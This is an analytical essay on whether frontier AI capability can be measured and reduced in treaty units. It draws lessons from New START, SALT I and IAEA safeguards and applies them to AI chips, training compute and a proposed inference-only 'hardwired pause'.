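# Can frontier AI capability be counted and reduced in discrete units?

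## What a countable weapon is, and what frontier AI is made of

The parties to an arms reduction treaty choose something both can count, such as missiles, warheads or ships. They agree how many each may keep and reduce their holdings to that number, often in stages with a check at the end of each. The item they choose is the treaty's unit of account. A counting rule sets how much each item adds to the total, regardless of what the item can actually do.

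Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them, has no agreed unit of this kind, which is a practical obstacle to any phased reduction. Suppose two governments agree to halve their AI capability in four steps. They need to know what one step consists of, whether the other side has taken it, and how quickly the other side could regain the capability it gave up. Possible units include the chips that do the calculating, the computation used to train a model, the number of AI systems in use, the file that holds a finished model, and scores on tests of ability. Nuclear negotiators faced a similar choice, and their record shows how a workable unit comes about and how it can fail.

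### How arms treaties chose what to count

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, in 2010. The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* limited each side to a combined total of 700 deployed intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers; 1,550 warheads counted on them; and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each side could arrange its forces as it liked within those limits.

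Much of the text deals with when an item begins to exist. A missile entered the count when it first left the factory, a silo when workers first installed and closed its door, and a bomber when its airframe first came out of the assembly shop. If a country stored a missile in separate stages, the first stage counted as the missile. The two governments wrote down these conventions because they needed an object and a moment that both would recognise.

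The rules for warheads were less uniform. Under New START, inspectors counted the actual re-entry vehicles on missiles, the cones that each protect one warhead on its way down. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that START I, the 1991 treaty, instead attributed a certain number of warheads to each missile and bomber. START I also used throw-weight, roughly the payload a missile could lift, as a unit of account. The State Department's *START Treaty* text capped the total throw-weight of each side's missiles at 3,600 metric tons.

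For bombers, New START used a much cruder rule of one warhead per aircraft, although each aircraft could carry between 6 and 20. Kristensen (2010), an analyst of nuclear forces, applied the rule to the arsenals of the day. The United States would count as deploying about 1,650 strategic warheads when it had some 2,100, and Russia about 1,740 when it had 2,600. The 1,310 uncounted warheads were more than Britain, China, France, India, Israel and Pakistan held between them. American officials said that Washington had wanted real numbers but Moscow would not let inspectors into the storage bunkers at its bomber bases, so the parties counted the aircraft, which they could check.

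New START expired on February 5, 2026, and no binding limit replaced it (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Russia's foreign minister told parliament that month that his country would keep to the treaty's ceilings for as long as the United States did. That promise may not hold, but he could state it in one sentence because both governments already knew how to count the weapons the treaty limited.

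Nuclear material needs a different kind of unit because plutonium does not come in items. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian material to weapons, uses the "significant quantity". Its safeguards glossary defines this as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The amount is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms for uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which allows for losses during manufacturing. The IAEA also lists conversion times, which estimate how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb if it had everything else ready. Plutonium metal takes 7 to 10 days, pure plutonium compounds one to three weeks, plutonium in spent reactor fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. Inspectors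 plan their visits around these times.

The significant quantity is partly an administrative figure, though it looks like a physical one. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that a bomb can be made with less material, and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms of plutonium where the IAEA uses 8. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which it could hardly afford. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the advisers who proposed the values in 1977 offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections. Still, the unit has been useful for decades because it links a weight that inspectors can measure to one possible bomb and to a target time for detecting a diversion.

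### A launcher that carried more and more

The unit being counted can also differ from the thing that worries people. The standard case is the Interim Agreement, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972 as the offensive-weapons half of SALT I, the first American-Soviet agreement on strategic arms. It froze land-based ICBM launchers at existing levels, which were 1,054 American and an estimated 1,618 Soviet, including those under construction. The United States could have up to 710 launch tubes on submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950, but each new tube beyond 656 for the United States and 740 for the Soviet Union had to replace an older launcher. There were no inspectors, so each side monitored the other with satellites and similar means, and both promised not to interfere with that monitoring.

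The agreement set no limit on the number of warheads per missile, and it expressly allowed modernization. It did try to limit missile quality somewhat by restricting size. Neither side could enlarge a silo by more than 10 to 15 percent, or turn a launcher for light missiles into one for heavy missiles. These restrictions were shaky because the Soviet delegation would not agree to a common definition of a heavy missile, and the Americans had to record their own in a unilateral statement.

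Meanwhile, engineers had learned to put several warheads on one missile and send each to a separate target, using the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV. According to the Naval Submarine League, the United States began fitting MIRVs to the Minuteman III, with three warheads, in 1970 and to the submarine-launched Poseidon, which could carry ten, in 1971. *The Origin of MIRV* dates the first Soviet deployments to 1975 on land and 1978 at sea. The number of American strategic missiles had not grown since 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so anyone counting only launchers would have missed the added warheads.

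The gap grew wider on the Soviet side. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* (2010), using estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American research and advocacy group, put ICBM warheads at roughly 2,200 for each country in 1975. By 1980 the American total was the same, but the Soviet total was 5,630 on about 1,400 missiles, an average of four per missile. The 308 SS-18 missiles carried ten warheads each, so less than a quarter of the missiles held more than half of the warheads. The Soviet Union had fewer land-based launchers than in 1972, but more than two and a half times as many ICBM warheads as in 1975.

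These warhead figures are less certain than the launcher figures. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, reproduce the Pentagon's published totals for Soviet missiles and bombers together: 5,000 warheads in January 1979, 6,000 a year later and 7,000 in January 1981. The figure of 5,630 warheads on ICBMs alone is hard to reconcile with a total of 6,000. Norris and Cochran found the Pentagon's public numbers lower than their own in every case, and attributed the difference to secrecy and to definitions, such as whether to include reserve weapons. American intelligence also did not know exactly how many warheads a Soviet missile carried, so Norris and Cochran assumed the most it could carry or used a treaty's counting rule. The direction of change is not in doubt, but warheads mattered more than launchers and were harder to observe.

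Air & Space Forces Magazine argues that the launcher freeze hastened the multiplication of warheads, because the sensible response to a limit on launchers is to load each one fully. The freeze can't be the whole explanation, since the United States flight-tested a MIRV (multiple-warhead) system in 1968, before there was any agreement, and the first decisions go back to the early 1960s. But the freeze still allowed each side to add warheads to its missiles, and this was deliberate. Arms Control Wonk (2016), a blog on nuclear policy, recounts that an official advisory committee had told the Nixon administration that it could monitor a ban on flight tests without on-site inspection, but the administration wanted to keep its freedom of action. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later wrote in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* that multiple warheads had been making the SALT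 approach obsolete, because an attacker could hope to overwhelm the other side's silos even when both sides had equal numbers of missiles. The OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history, likewise describes new Soviet missiles that stayed within SALT I's limits but became a real threat to the American Minuteman force once they had MIRVs and better accuracy.

### Five tests for a unit of account

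These cases suggest five questions to put to anything that someone proposes to count.

1. Can an inspector tell the items from one another, and from things that merely resemble them, well enough to count them?
2. Can the other parties observe the items, at a cost in secrecy that the owner will accept?
3. Does the count rise and fall with the capability that the parties care about?
4. When an owner gives up an item, does it stay gone, or can the owner cheaply copy it back?
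5. Does rebuilding take long enough for the others to notice and respond?

The five tests overlap with the conditions for feasible arms control that Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, draw from past agreements: clarity about what the rule covers, the ability to comply and to verify that others comply, and a small number of countries whose consent is necessary. Lamberth and Scharre treat the desire for restraint as a separate matter. It is also separate from the five tests, because even a perfect unit of account would not make anyone want to disarm.

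A missile silo is a model case of a countable weapon. Silos are easy to count because they are large, fixed structures with hardly any other purpose. A War on the Rocks article on verifying limits on AI contrasts them with fermenters, which may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Silos are also easy to observe, and SALT I relied on satellites to do so. How much observation is enough remains a political question. The same article recalls that in the test-ban talks of early 1963, Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven, and seismologists had set neither number. Demolishing a silo eliminates it until the country builds another, and New START had agreed procedures for elimination and gave each side the right to inspect the result. Rebuilding is slow. The Federation of American Scientists says the Soviet Union was deploying about 200 ICBMs a year during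 the SALT I years. At that pace, a country that had given up 400 launchers would need two years to restore them, in view of the other side's satellites.

The number of silos is a poor measure of capability, because one silo can hold a missile with one warhead or with ten. Naval negotiators faced the same difficulty in 1929–30, when they looked for a "yardstick" to compare cruisers of different sizes and guns.

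A warhead count tracks destructive power much more closely than a launcher count does, but warheads are small, stored in bunkers, and can be put back on missiles. Kristensen stressed that New START did not require the destruction of any warheads. The United States had a large reserve in storage and room for more warheads on its missiles, so it could have raised its deployed total without building a launcher. That is a good reason to limit both launchers and warheads, as New START did. The launcher ceiling limits how many stored warheads can return to service, and the warhead ceiling limits what each launcher delivers.

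### How a frontier model comes about

The kind of AI model behind a modern chatbot consists of a very long list of numbers, called the model weights, and a fairly short program that combines those numbers with an input to produce an output. Developers produce the weights by training the model, not by writing them by hand.

At the start of training the weights are random. The developer feeds in text cut into short pieces, called tokens, and the model predicts each token from those before it. The training program compares each prediction with the actual token, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. As this repeats, batch after batch, over trillions of tokens, the average error, which researchers call log-perplexity, falls. The model picks up grammar, facts, programming and some reasoning, since all of these help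 with prediction. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on mathematics or coding problems where a program can check the result and reward success.

All of this is arithmetic, and researchers measure it in FLOP, the number of individual operations. The total used to produce a model is its training compute. A common approximation for the main phase is six operations per weight per token. A hypothetical model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens of text, would therefore need 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An ordinary computer would take impractically long to do this, so developers connect thousands of specialised chips in a data centre. Most of these chips are Nvidia's, and each does many multiplications at once. If 10,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second (FLOP/s, which measures speed rather than quantity), training takes a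 little over 17 days. Half as many chips would produce the same model in about 35 days.

The finished weights are stored in a file. At two bytes per weight, the example model takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Running the model to get answers is called inference. It needs about two operations per weight for each token, so producing one token takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training. But a popular service produces tokens around the clock for millions of people, and a model working through a hard problem may produce many thousands of tokens for one reply. Training and inference can use the same chips, so an operator can train a model on a cluster one month and run many copies of it there the next.

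Three other ingredients are harder to see from outside: algorithms, data and staff. The algorithms include the design of the network, the way the training program adjusts weights, and the techniques that keep thousands of chips busy. The data is the text, images, code and practice problems from which the model learns. The staff are a fairly small number of researchers and engineers who know which methods work, and they often know things that nobody has published.

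The useful way to sort these ingredients for a treaty is into stocks, which exist in some quantity at a given moment; flows, which build up over time; and information, which anyone who holds it can copy at almost no cost.

| Ingredient | Kind | What cutting it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Stock | Destroying them or locking them away |
| Training compute | Flow | Limiting future runs; nobody can take back a run that is over |
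| Inference | Flow | Switching systems off, which the operator can reverse |
| Model weights | Information | Deleting every copy |
| Algorithms | Information | No direct way once people know them |
| Data | Information | Deleting every copy, though much of it is on the public internet |
| Staff | Stock of people, who carry information | Moving them to other work, with their knowledge intact |

A missile silo and a kilogram of plutonium are both stocks. Making frontier AI starts with a stock of chips, which carry out a flow of computation over weeks or months, and ends with information. Most of the physical bulk, and so most of what an inspector could see, is at the start of this process, but a government would worry about what comes nearer the end.

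People looking for a nuclear parallel therefore settle on chips. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) calls computing power the closest analogue to fissile material but argues that the analogy fails. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced chips, using machines from one Dutch supplier, ASML. But smugglers have moved advanced chips into China despite export controls, and Chinese firms may eventually learn to make their own. Trained models are software, and know-how spreads by copying. The article also argues that a first nuclear bomb gives its owner a decisive capability, whereas the value of AI increases gradually.

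The last point means that nobody has identified a significant quantity for AI, an amount of some ingredient that corresponds to one weapon. Some ingredients could still be worth counting. AI Frontiers argues against a regime that keeps a technology away from those who lack it, which requires an ingredient that outsiders cannot get. A reduction among those who already have the technology does not require one. Governments limited launchers and cruisers, whose value was also a matter of degree. War on the Rocks is more hopeful about the hardware, since a training cluster is an industrial installation that draws power, needs cooling and depends on a concentrated supply chain. It cautions, however, that the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products and military programs, and that an inspector who tries to find out which will learn much that the owner wants to keep secret.

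## Counting and retiring AI chips

Chips are the part of frontier AI most like a missile launcher. They are manufactured objects with serial numbers, each costs as much as a car, and no developer can train a frontier model without them. Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* that people can quantify and audit computing power with little ambiguity once they have good rules, and that large amounts of it are scarce and hard to produce, like enriched uranium. The rules are harder to write than this suggests, because a chip that performs poorly on one task can perform well on another.

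### What one chip counts for

The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which expresses a chip's capacity as a multiple of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip from 2022. American export rules instead use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. If a chip can work with several lengths, the highest result counts. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so without the multiplication a manufacturer could double a chip's score by quoting its speed on shorter numbers.

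Arithmetic speed is the natural measure if the worry is training, but the bottleneck in inference is usually memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read from its own memory. To produce a token, the chip has to read the model's weights, and it does very little arithmetic with each one. For the hypothetical model with 100 billion weights from the previous section, an H100 running at its rated speeds would take about 0.2 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token and about 60 milliseconds to read the 200 gigabytes of weights. The weights are too big for one H100, so several would share the work, but the proportion would stay the same. Operators narrow the gap by answering many users at once, so that one reading serves them all. Even so, *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) reports that chips use only a single-digit percentage of their arithmetic capacity during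 this work. *The Inference Unbundling*, an analysis by the investor Wing VC, gives a similar figure of under 50 trillion operations per second on an H100 rated at 990 trillion.

The table applies both measures to four Nvidia chips, using approximate published ratings.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | H100-equivalents by arithmetic | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | H100-equivalents by bandwidth |
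|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 5,000 | 0.32 | 2.04 | 0.61 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,800 | 1 | 3.35 | 1 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,400 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 1.19 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 2.28 | 8.0 | 2.39 |

The H20 is hard to count in H100 equivalents because the answer depends on what is measured. Nvidia designed the chip for Chinese customers, keeping its arithmetic performance under an American limit but giving it fast memory. It has about a seventh of an H100's arithmetic performance and nearly a fifth more memory bandwidth. Similarly, after 1972 the superpowers froze the number of missile launchers but kept adding warheads.

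Suppose a company owns 10,000 each of the A100, H20, H100 and B200. Its 40,000 chips equal about 37,500 H100s when measured by arithmetic, or about 51,900 when measured by bandwidth. If a treaty halved the number of chips, the company could scrap its A100s and H20s and keep 87 percent of its arithmetic. If the treaty halved arithmetic, a company that mainly wanted to serve customers could give up its H100s and about 3,800 B200s and keep 63 percent of its bandwidth. If the treaty halved bandwidth, a company that mainly wanted to train models could keep two-thirds of its arithmetic. Negotiators could close these loopholes by capping both arithmetic and bandwidth, much as New START capped both launchers and warheads.

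Conversion rates also become outdated. The B200 has circuits for 4-bit numbers, which the H100 lacks. A developer who learns to work in 4 bits gets about 4.5 times the H100's best speed from a B200, rather than the 2.28 times listed in the table. A treaty could tolerate an error of that size, since New START's rule of counting each bomber as one warhead was much less accurate. But bombers stayed in service for decades, while Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every year or two.

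### How many chips there are, and who has them

There is no public register of AI chips, so estimates rely on sales records, company documents and similar sources. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide by Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on the industry. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them and attributes another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. The paper gives these figures as chips, but if the underlying data are in H100-equivalents, as such data often are, the number of physical chips is different and probably lower, so a treaty would have to specify which unit it counts.

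Annual production of AI chips is large compared with the existing stock. The Hudson Institute cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States will produce about 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026 and that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, will produce between 62,000 and 160,000. The B300 is a newer Nvidia chip than the H100, so the unit of count has already changed. If a B300 counts as about 2.3 H100s, roughly its ratio in 16-bit arithmetic, American production in 2026 would be nearly 16 million H100-equivalents, or about three-quarters of Epoch AI's total if that total is in the same unit. The comparison is rough, but at this rate an inventory taken at the start of negotiations would be badly out of date by the time the parties signed an agreement.

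China holds between 5 and 6 percent of the stock of AI chips by Epoch AI's count. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that the whole country has less hardware than OpenAI. But China's share could grow quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) reports an estimate that a change in American export policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s, a chip with the arithmetic speed of an H100 and faster memory. That is more than twice as many comparable chips as Chinese factories were likely to make in the year, and close to Epoch AI's total for China.

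### Which chips an inspector could find

Anyone trying to locate existing chips can use paper records, people who know about the chips, and physical traces of the buildings that house them. Fithian relies heavily on paper records. He argues that AI chips are expensive capital goods, and that a business that buys $10 million worth of computers will report the purchase to the tax authorities to get the deduction. This is a good argument for companies in countries with functioning tax systems, but it doesn't help much with a military program that pays no tax.

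Larger data centres leave much more physical evidence than smaller ones. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, which look out of place on a building of its size. Satellites can usually identify it. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses the same kind of chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites. The world has somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, among millions of other businesses that use as much power.

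The threshold of 10,000 is uncertain. It rests on one open-source project, a classifier for satellite images, which caught every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better, but the figure also assumes that nobody is hiding the site. If a state is actively concealing sites, Koopmanschap and Barten think that ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out. They estimate that a thorough search of the records would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, which is a very loose upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

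New chips are much easier to follow than old ones, because nearly all of them pass through a few factories. TSMC makes almost all the processors and does most of the packaging that joins them to their memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. Inspectors at these plants could register each chip and follow it to its destination. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes such a regime, based on a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under it, every cluster above a certain size would move into monitored data centres, and only those data centres would receive new chips.

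Negotiators would have to agree on the stage of production at which something counts as a chip, as they once did for missiles. The silicon die, the memory and the finished package are separate objects, and a country can stockpile the parts. According to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*, Huawei stockpiled both dies and memory before American controls took effect, and TSMC has helped to produce more than three million advanced dies for Chinese firms. A count that began at packaging would miss these parts until someone assembled them.

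Unlike missiles, chips can have monitoring features built in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an American bill, the Chip Security Act, that would let the Secretary of Commerce monitor how buyers use exported chips. The hardware mechanisms are mostly for future chips. Many of the millions of chips already in use lack them, so inspectors would have to check those from outside, with cameras, power meters and visits.

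### How a stock gets smaller

The first step in reducing the stock of AI chips is to stop adding to it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists ways to do this. Inspectors could limit a factory to a maximum number of chips or to authorised designs, or use satellite images and electricity readings to check that it has shut down. Chip factories are large, few and easy to recognise, and Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could build a secret one for frontier AI chips today.

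A pause in AI development does not by itself stop the stock of AI chips from growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a verified American-Chinese pause from 2035 to 2040, in which inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Computing power keeps growing during the pause even if both sides comply fully, so the later a party secretly resumed development, the less time it would need to catch up with the frozen frontier.

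If production stops, chips leave the stock as they break or stop being worth running. How long that takes is disputed, mainly among investors. The big cloud companies spread the cost of their servers over five or six years in their accounts, but the investor Michael Burry argued in late 2025 that two or three years was more accurate. There is less public evidence on physical wear. Meta reported that faulty chips or their memory interrupted the training of its Llama 3 model 220 times in 54 days, on 16,384 H100s. That is about 9 faults a year for every 100 chips, though a fault that interrupts training doesn't necessarily ruin the chip.

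These estimates probably understate how long chips would last under a treaty. Owners retire a working chip when a newer one does the same job for less money, so the argument between Burry and the cloud companies is largely about how fast Nvidia improves its products. Without newer chips, owners would not have this reason to retire old ones and would run them until they failed.

How quickly the fleet shrinks also depends on the age of its chips. Suppose production has doubled every year and every chip lasts exactly six years. Most of the fleet is then young, so it shrinks by less than 2 percent in the first year after production halts. After three years 89 percent of the chips still work, after five years about half do, and the rest fail in the sixth. With a three-year life, 14 percent are gone after one year, 43 percent after two and all after three. Real chips would fail at more varied ages,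 but attrition would still start slowly and speed up. Attrition would therefore be a poor way to meet a treaty's requirement for equal annual reductions, so the parties would have to take working chips out of service.

Owners could store the chips under seal, or switch them off and let inspectors continuously confirm that they stay off. Both options are cheap, but an owner could reverse either one about as quickly as it could reconnect the machines. The American reserve of warheads under New START posed a similar problem. Destroying the chips is permanent and easy, since a shredder is enough. Confirming that the boards going into the shredder are working chips of the declared type is harder, but inspectors could do it by checking serial numbers and testing a sample. Owners would also want something in return for destroying equipment that cost them billions of dollars and still earned money.

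### The hardwired pause

To try to get around that last difficulty, an October 2026 working paper by more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposes giving the owners other chips instead. Three of the researchers (Fithian, the economist Barry Eichengreen and the philosopher Wesley Holliday) summarise the plan in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an op-ed that Mint carried in English. Fithian and Holliday explained it further to Nautilus.

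The plan distinguishes training-capable chips, such as the ones Nvidia sells today, from inference-only chips, which can run existing models quickly but are impractical for training new ones. Governments would halt production of training-capable chips and let manufacturers produce inference-only chips instead. They would also hold a census to find and register the great majority of existing training-capable chips. Owners could then keep using these chips for a while, subject to checks that nobody was training on them, and would phase them out as replacements arrived. The public would still have chatbots and companies would keep their revenue, but the training of new frontier models would stop for perhaps ten years. The plan would allow an exception for internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work.

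They rely on the supply chain for enforcement. ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on one German company, Zeiss, for mirrors. They also rely on the scale of any violation worth worrying about. Fithian estimates that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. The op-ed argues that going well beyond that would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that the evader would have to convince the world throughout that the chips were being used for something else. David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, also favors targeting chips, arguing in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (2026) that stopping AI is possible but requires it.

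The authors assume that the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify that the other is pausing. The two governments need not trust each other, because the authors expect the prospect of future losses to discourage cheating, as in any repeated game. They concede that policymakers may lack the patience, that an incomplete census could make the pause fail, and that developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them. The ten years also depend on how efficient training becomes, because more efficient methods would make cheating easier to hide. Fithian says that the verification tools are still being developed and will take some time to become solid.

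### Can a chip run models but not train them?

The plan depends on distinguishing training chips from inference chips, but today they are mostly the same chips. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists Nvidia's H100 and B200 as the standard choice for both frontier training and flexible inference. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that training chips also suit inference because they offer fast arithmetic to read the prompt, fast memory to produce the answer, and links between chips when one is too small for the model.

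Holliday says that an inference-only chip would restrict certain operations that training requires. Training does require an extra step, in which the chip works backwards from the error to each weight, but this step consists mostly of the same kind of matrix multiplication as inference. A chip that can multiply any matrices it receives and write new values to its memory can therefore train a model, even if it does so badly.

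Scher and Thiergart (2025) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that some chips sold for inference, such as Amazon's Inferentia, could probably be repurposed for training without much effort. Others may already be unsuitable for training, for instance because they perform operations in an inflexible order. Future chips would have to be deliberately inefficient at training to be a credible sign that nobody is training models, and people would put substantial effort into getting around the limits. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of this approach as medium and estimate that it is one to four years away.

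How much worse at training inference-only chips must be depends on how many are built. If the world built ten for every training-capable chip it retired, each would have to be far more than ten times worse at training for total training capacity to fall much. Manufacturers would build a lot of them, because cheap inference is the economic attraction of the plan. The H20 gives an idea of the scale. It has little arithmetic throughput for its memory, much as one would want in an inference chip, but 100,000 H20s still have the arithmetic throughput of 15,000 H100s.

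A much firmer separation is possible if the manufacturer builds the model into the chip. Taalas, a Toronto company, has fixed the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, in the silicon of a demonstration chip called the HC1. ETN's *Raudalle poltettu LLM on äärimmäisen nopea*, a Finnish trade press report, puts the chip's speed at almost 17,000 tokens per second, against hundreds for ordinary graphics chips, and notes that replacing the model means making a new chip. Business interest in the approach seems real, since AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, acquired Taalas in August 2026, according to a news report that *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026) cites. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), by researchers at several Chinese institutions, proposes a similar design to save energy.

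A chip like this cannot train a successor to its own model, since nobody can rewrite the weights. It is unclear whether it can serve the plan's intended market. Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion weights, and frontier models are many times larger. According to ETN's report, the approach is unsuitable for general-purpose AI and cloud services because models change too quickly. Eichengreen et al. reasonably argue that models would stop changing during a pause, which would make chips tied to one model a better investment. That helps once a pause has begun, but it does not help to start one.

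Inference has also become central to training and fine-tuning, according to the Institute for Progress. When a model is trained by attempting mathematics or coding problems, generating the attempts can be most of the work, and only updating the weights strictly requires a training-capable chip. A large fleet of programmable inference chips could generate the attempts for a small hidden group of training-capable ones. Chips with a fixed model would be less useful for this, because they could only produce attempts from the old model, not the one being trained.

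The claim holds up well for chips with a model built in, but at a size that nobody has yet shown to be practical for frontier models. For programmable inference chips, which are closer to what the industry could soon produce in volume, the claim still describes a design goal. In the meantime, the pause would depend on verifying what ordinary chips are doing. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes the main techniques, such as recomputing a sample of the declared work, and cautions against devoting most technical and political effort to them.

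### What a smaller fleet can still do

If all of this worked and a country halved its stock of training-capable chips, a training run that would have used the whole fleet would take about twice as long. Fithian estimates that training Astra would have taken eight to twelve months with half the chips and 32 to 48 months with an eighth of them, and would have produced the same model. A chip limit therefore slows developers without capping the capability they can eventually reach. In practice, there is a limit to how long a run is worth making, because methods improve while it is under way and a developer may do better to start later. But a delay of years is still useful if the purpose is to gain time.

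Even the delay is not guaranteed, because developers can move chips from inference to training. If a company spends a quarter of its fleet on a training run and has to give up half the fleet, it can take the whole cut out of inference. The run finishes on schedule, and its customers get a third of the service they had before. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds that each step up in capability multiplies the computation needed, so developers who gave up a large share of their computation would lose less capability than one might expect. Chips therefore do about as poorly as silos did on the third of the five tests, whether the count rises and falls with capability.

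Inspectors can tell AI chips apart and count them once the parties agree on a conversion table, although they would have to examine the design to identify inference-only chips. Inspection reveals less than it might, because an inspector can read serial numbers without knowing what the chips are computing. The owner still has to disclose where its computing power is and how much it has, including any that its armed forces use, and inspectors could still miss small or hidden sites. A destroyed chip cannot be restored from a file.

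The fifth test is how long it takes to rebuild, which depends almost entirely on the factories. At the 2026 rate of production, the United States could replace five million H100-equivalents in about four months. Huawei, at its own rate, would need between a year and a half and three and a half years to replace half a million. The United States could therefore undo an equal percentage cut far more easily than China could, at least while Taiwan kept supplying American companies. A halt in production would lengthen these times, because the factories would have to be restarted first. The hardwired pause would give up part of that advantage, because it keeps the factories busy making inference-only chips. A government that wanted to break out would already have trained workers and running machines, and could go back to the old designs.

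## Counting the computation used to train a model

A treaty could also count the work that chips do. Lawmakers already use training compute to identify frontier AI. It is counted per model rather than per fleet of chips, and it is the same whether a developer ran many chips briefly or fewer chips for longer.

### Two ways to calculate it

One method starts from the model and uses the rule of six operations per weight per token. Two of the six, a multiplication and an addition, go into the model's prediction. The other four go into working backwards from the error: two to find how the weight affected it and two to pass it back to the previous layer of the network. The total is

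C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of weights (also called parameters) and D the number of tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission applies the EU's AI Act, give the example of a language model with 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹², or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The formula suits models that use all their weights for every token. Many recent models use only some of them, and for those P should include only the weights in use.

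The other method starts from the machines:

C = N × H × U × L.

Here N is the number of chips, H the peak speed of each in FLOP/s, U the average share of that speed they achieve, and L the length of the run in seconds. Sixteen H100s, which fill two ordinary servers, have a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. At 40 percent utilisation, they perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second together. A run of 10²² FLOP would take them about 18 days, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP about five years.

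The first formula requires the size of the model and the amount of training data, which developers often treat as trade secrets. An inspector who can count chips and monitor power use can estimate the result of the second formula from outside, although utilisation is partly a guess.

The Commission accepts either method and allows an error of 30 percent. A company that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP may therefore have used 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is over the EU's main threshold. The Commission's method, unlike the American rules for chips, counts every operation equally, regardless of how many bits its numbers have. Switching from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic can shorten a training run on chips that support it, but doesn't change the total FLOP.

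### What the laws count

The AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The amendments of July 2026 did not change this figure, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

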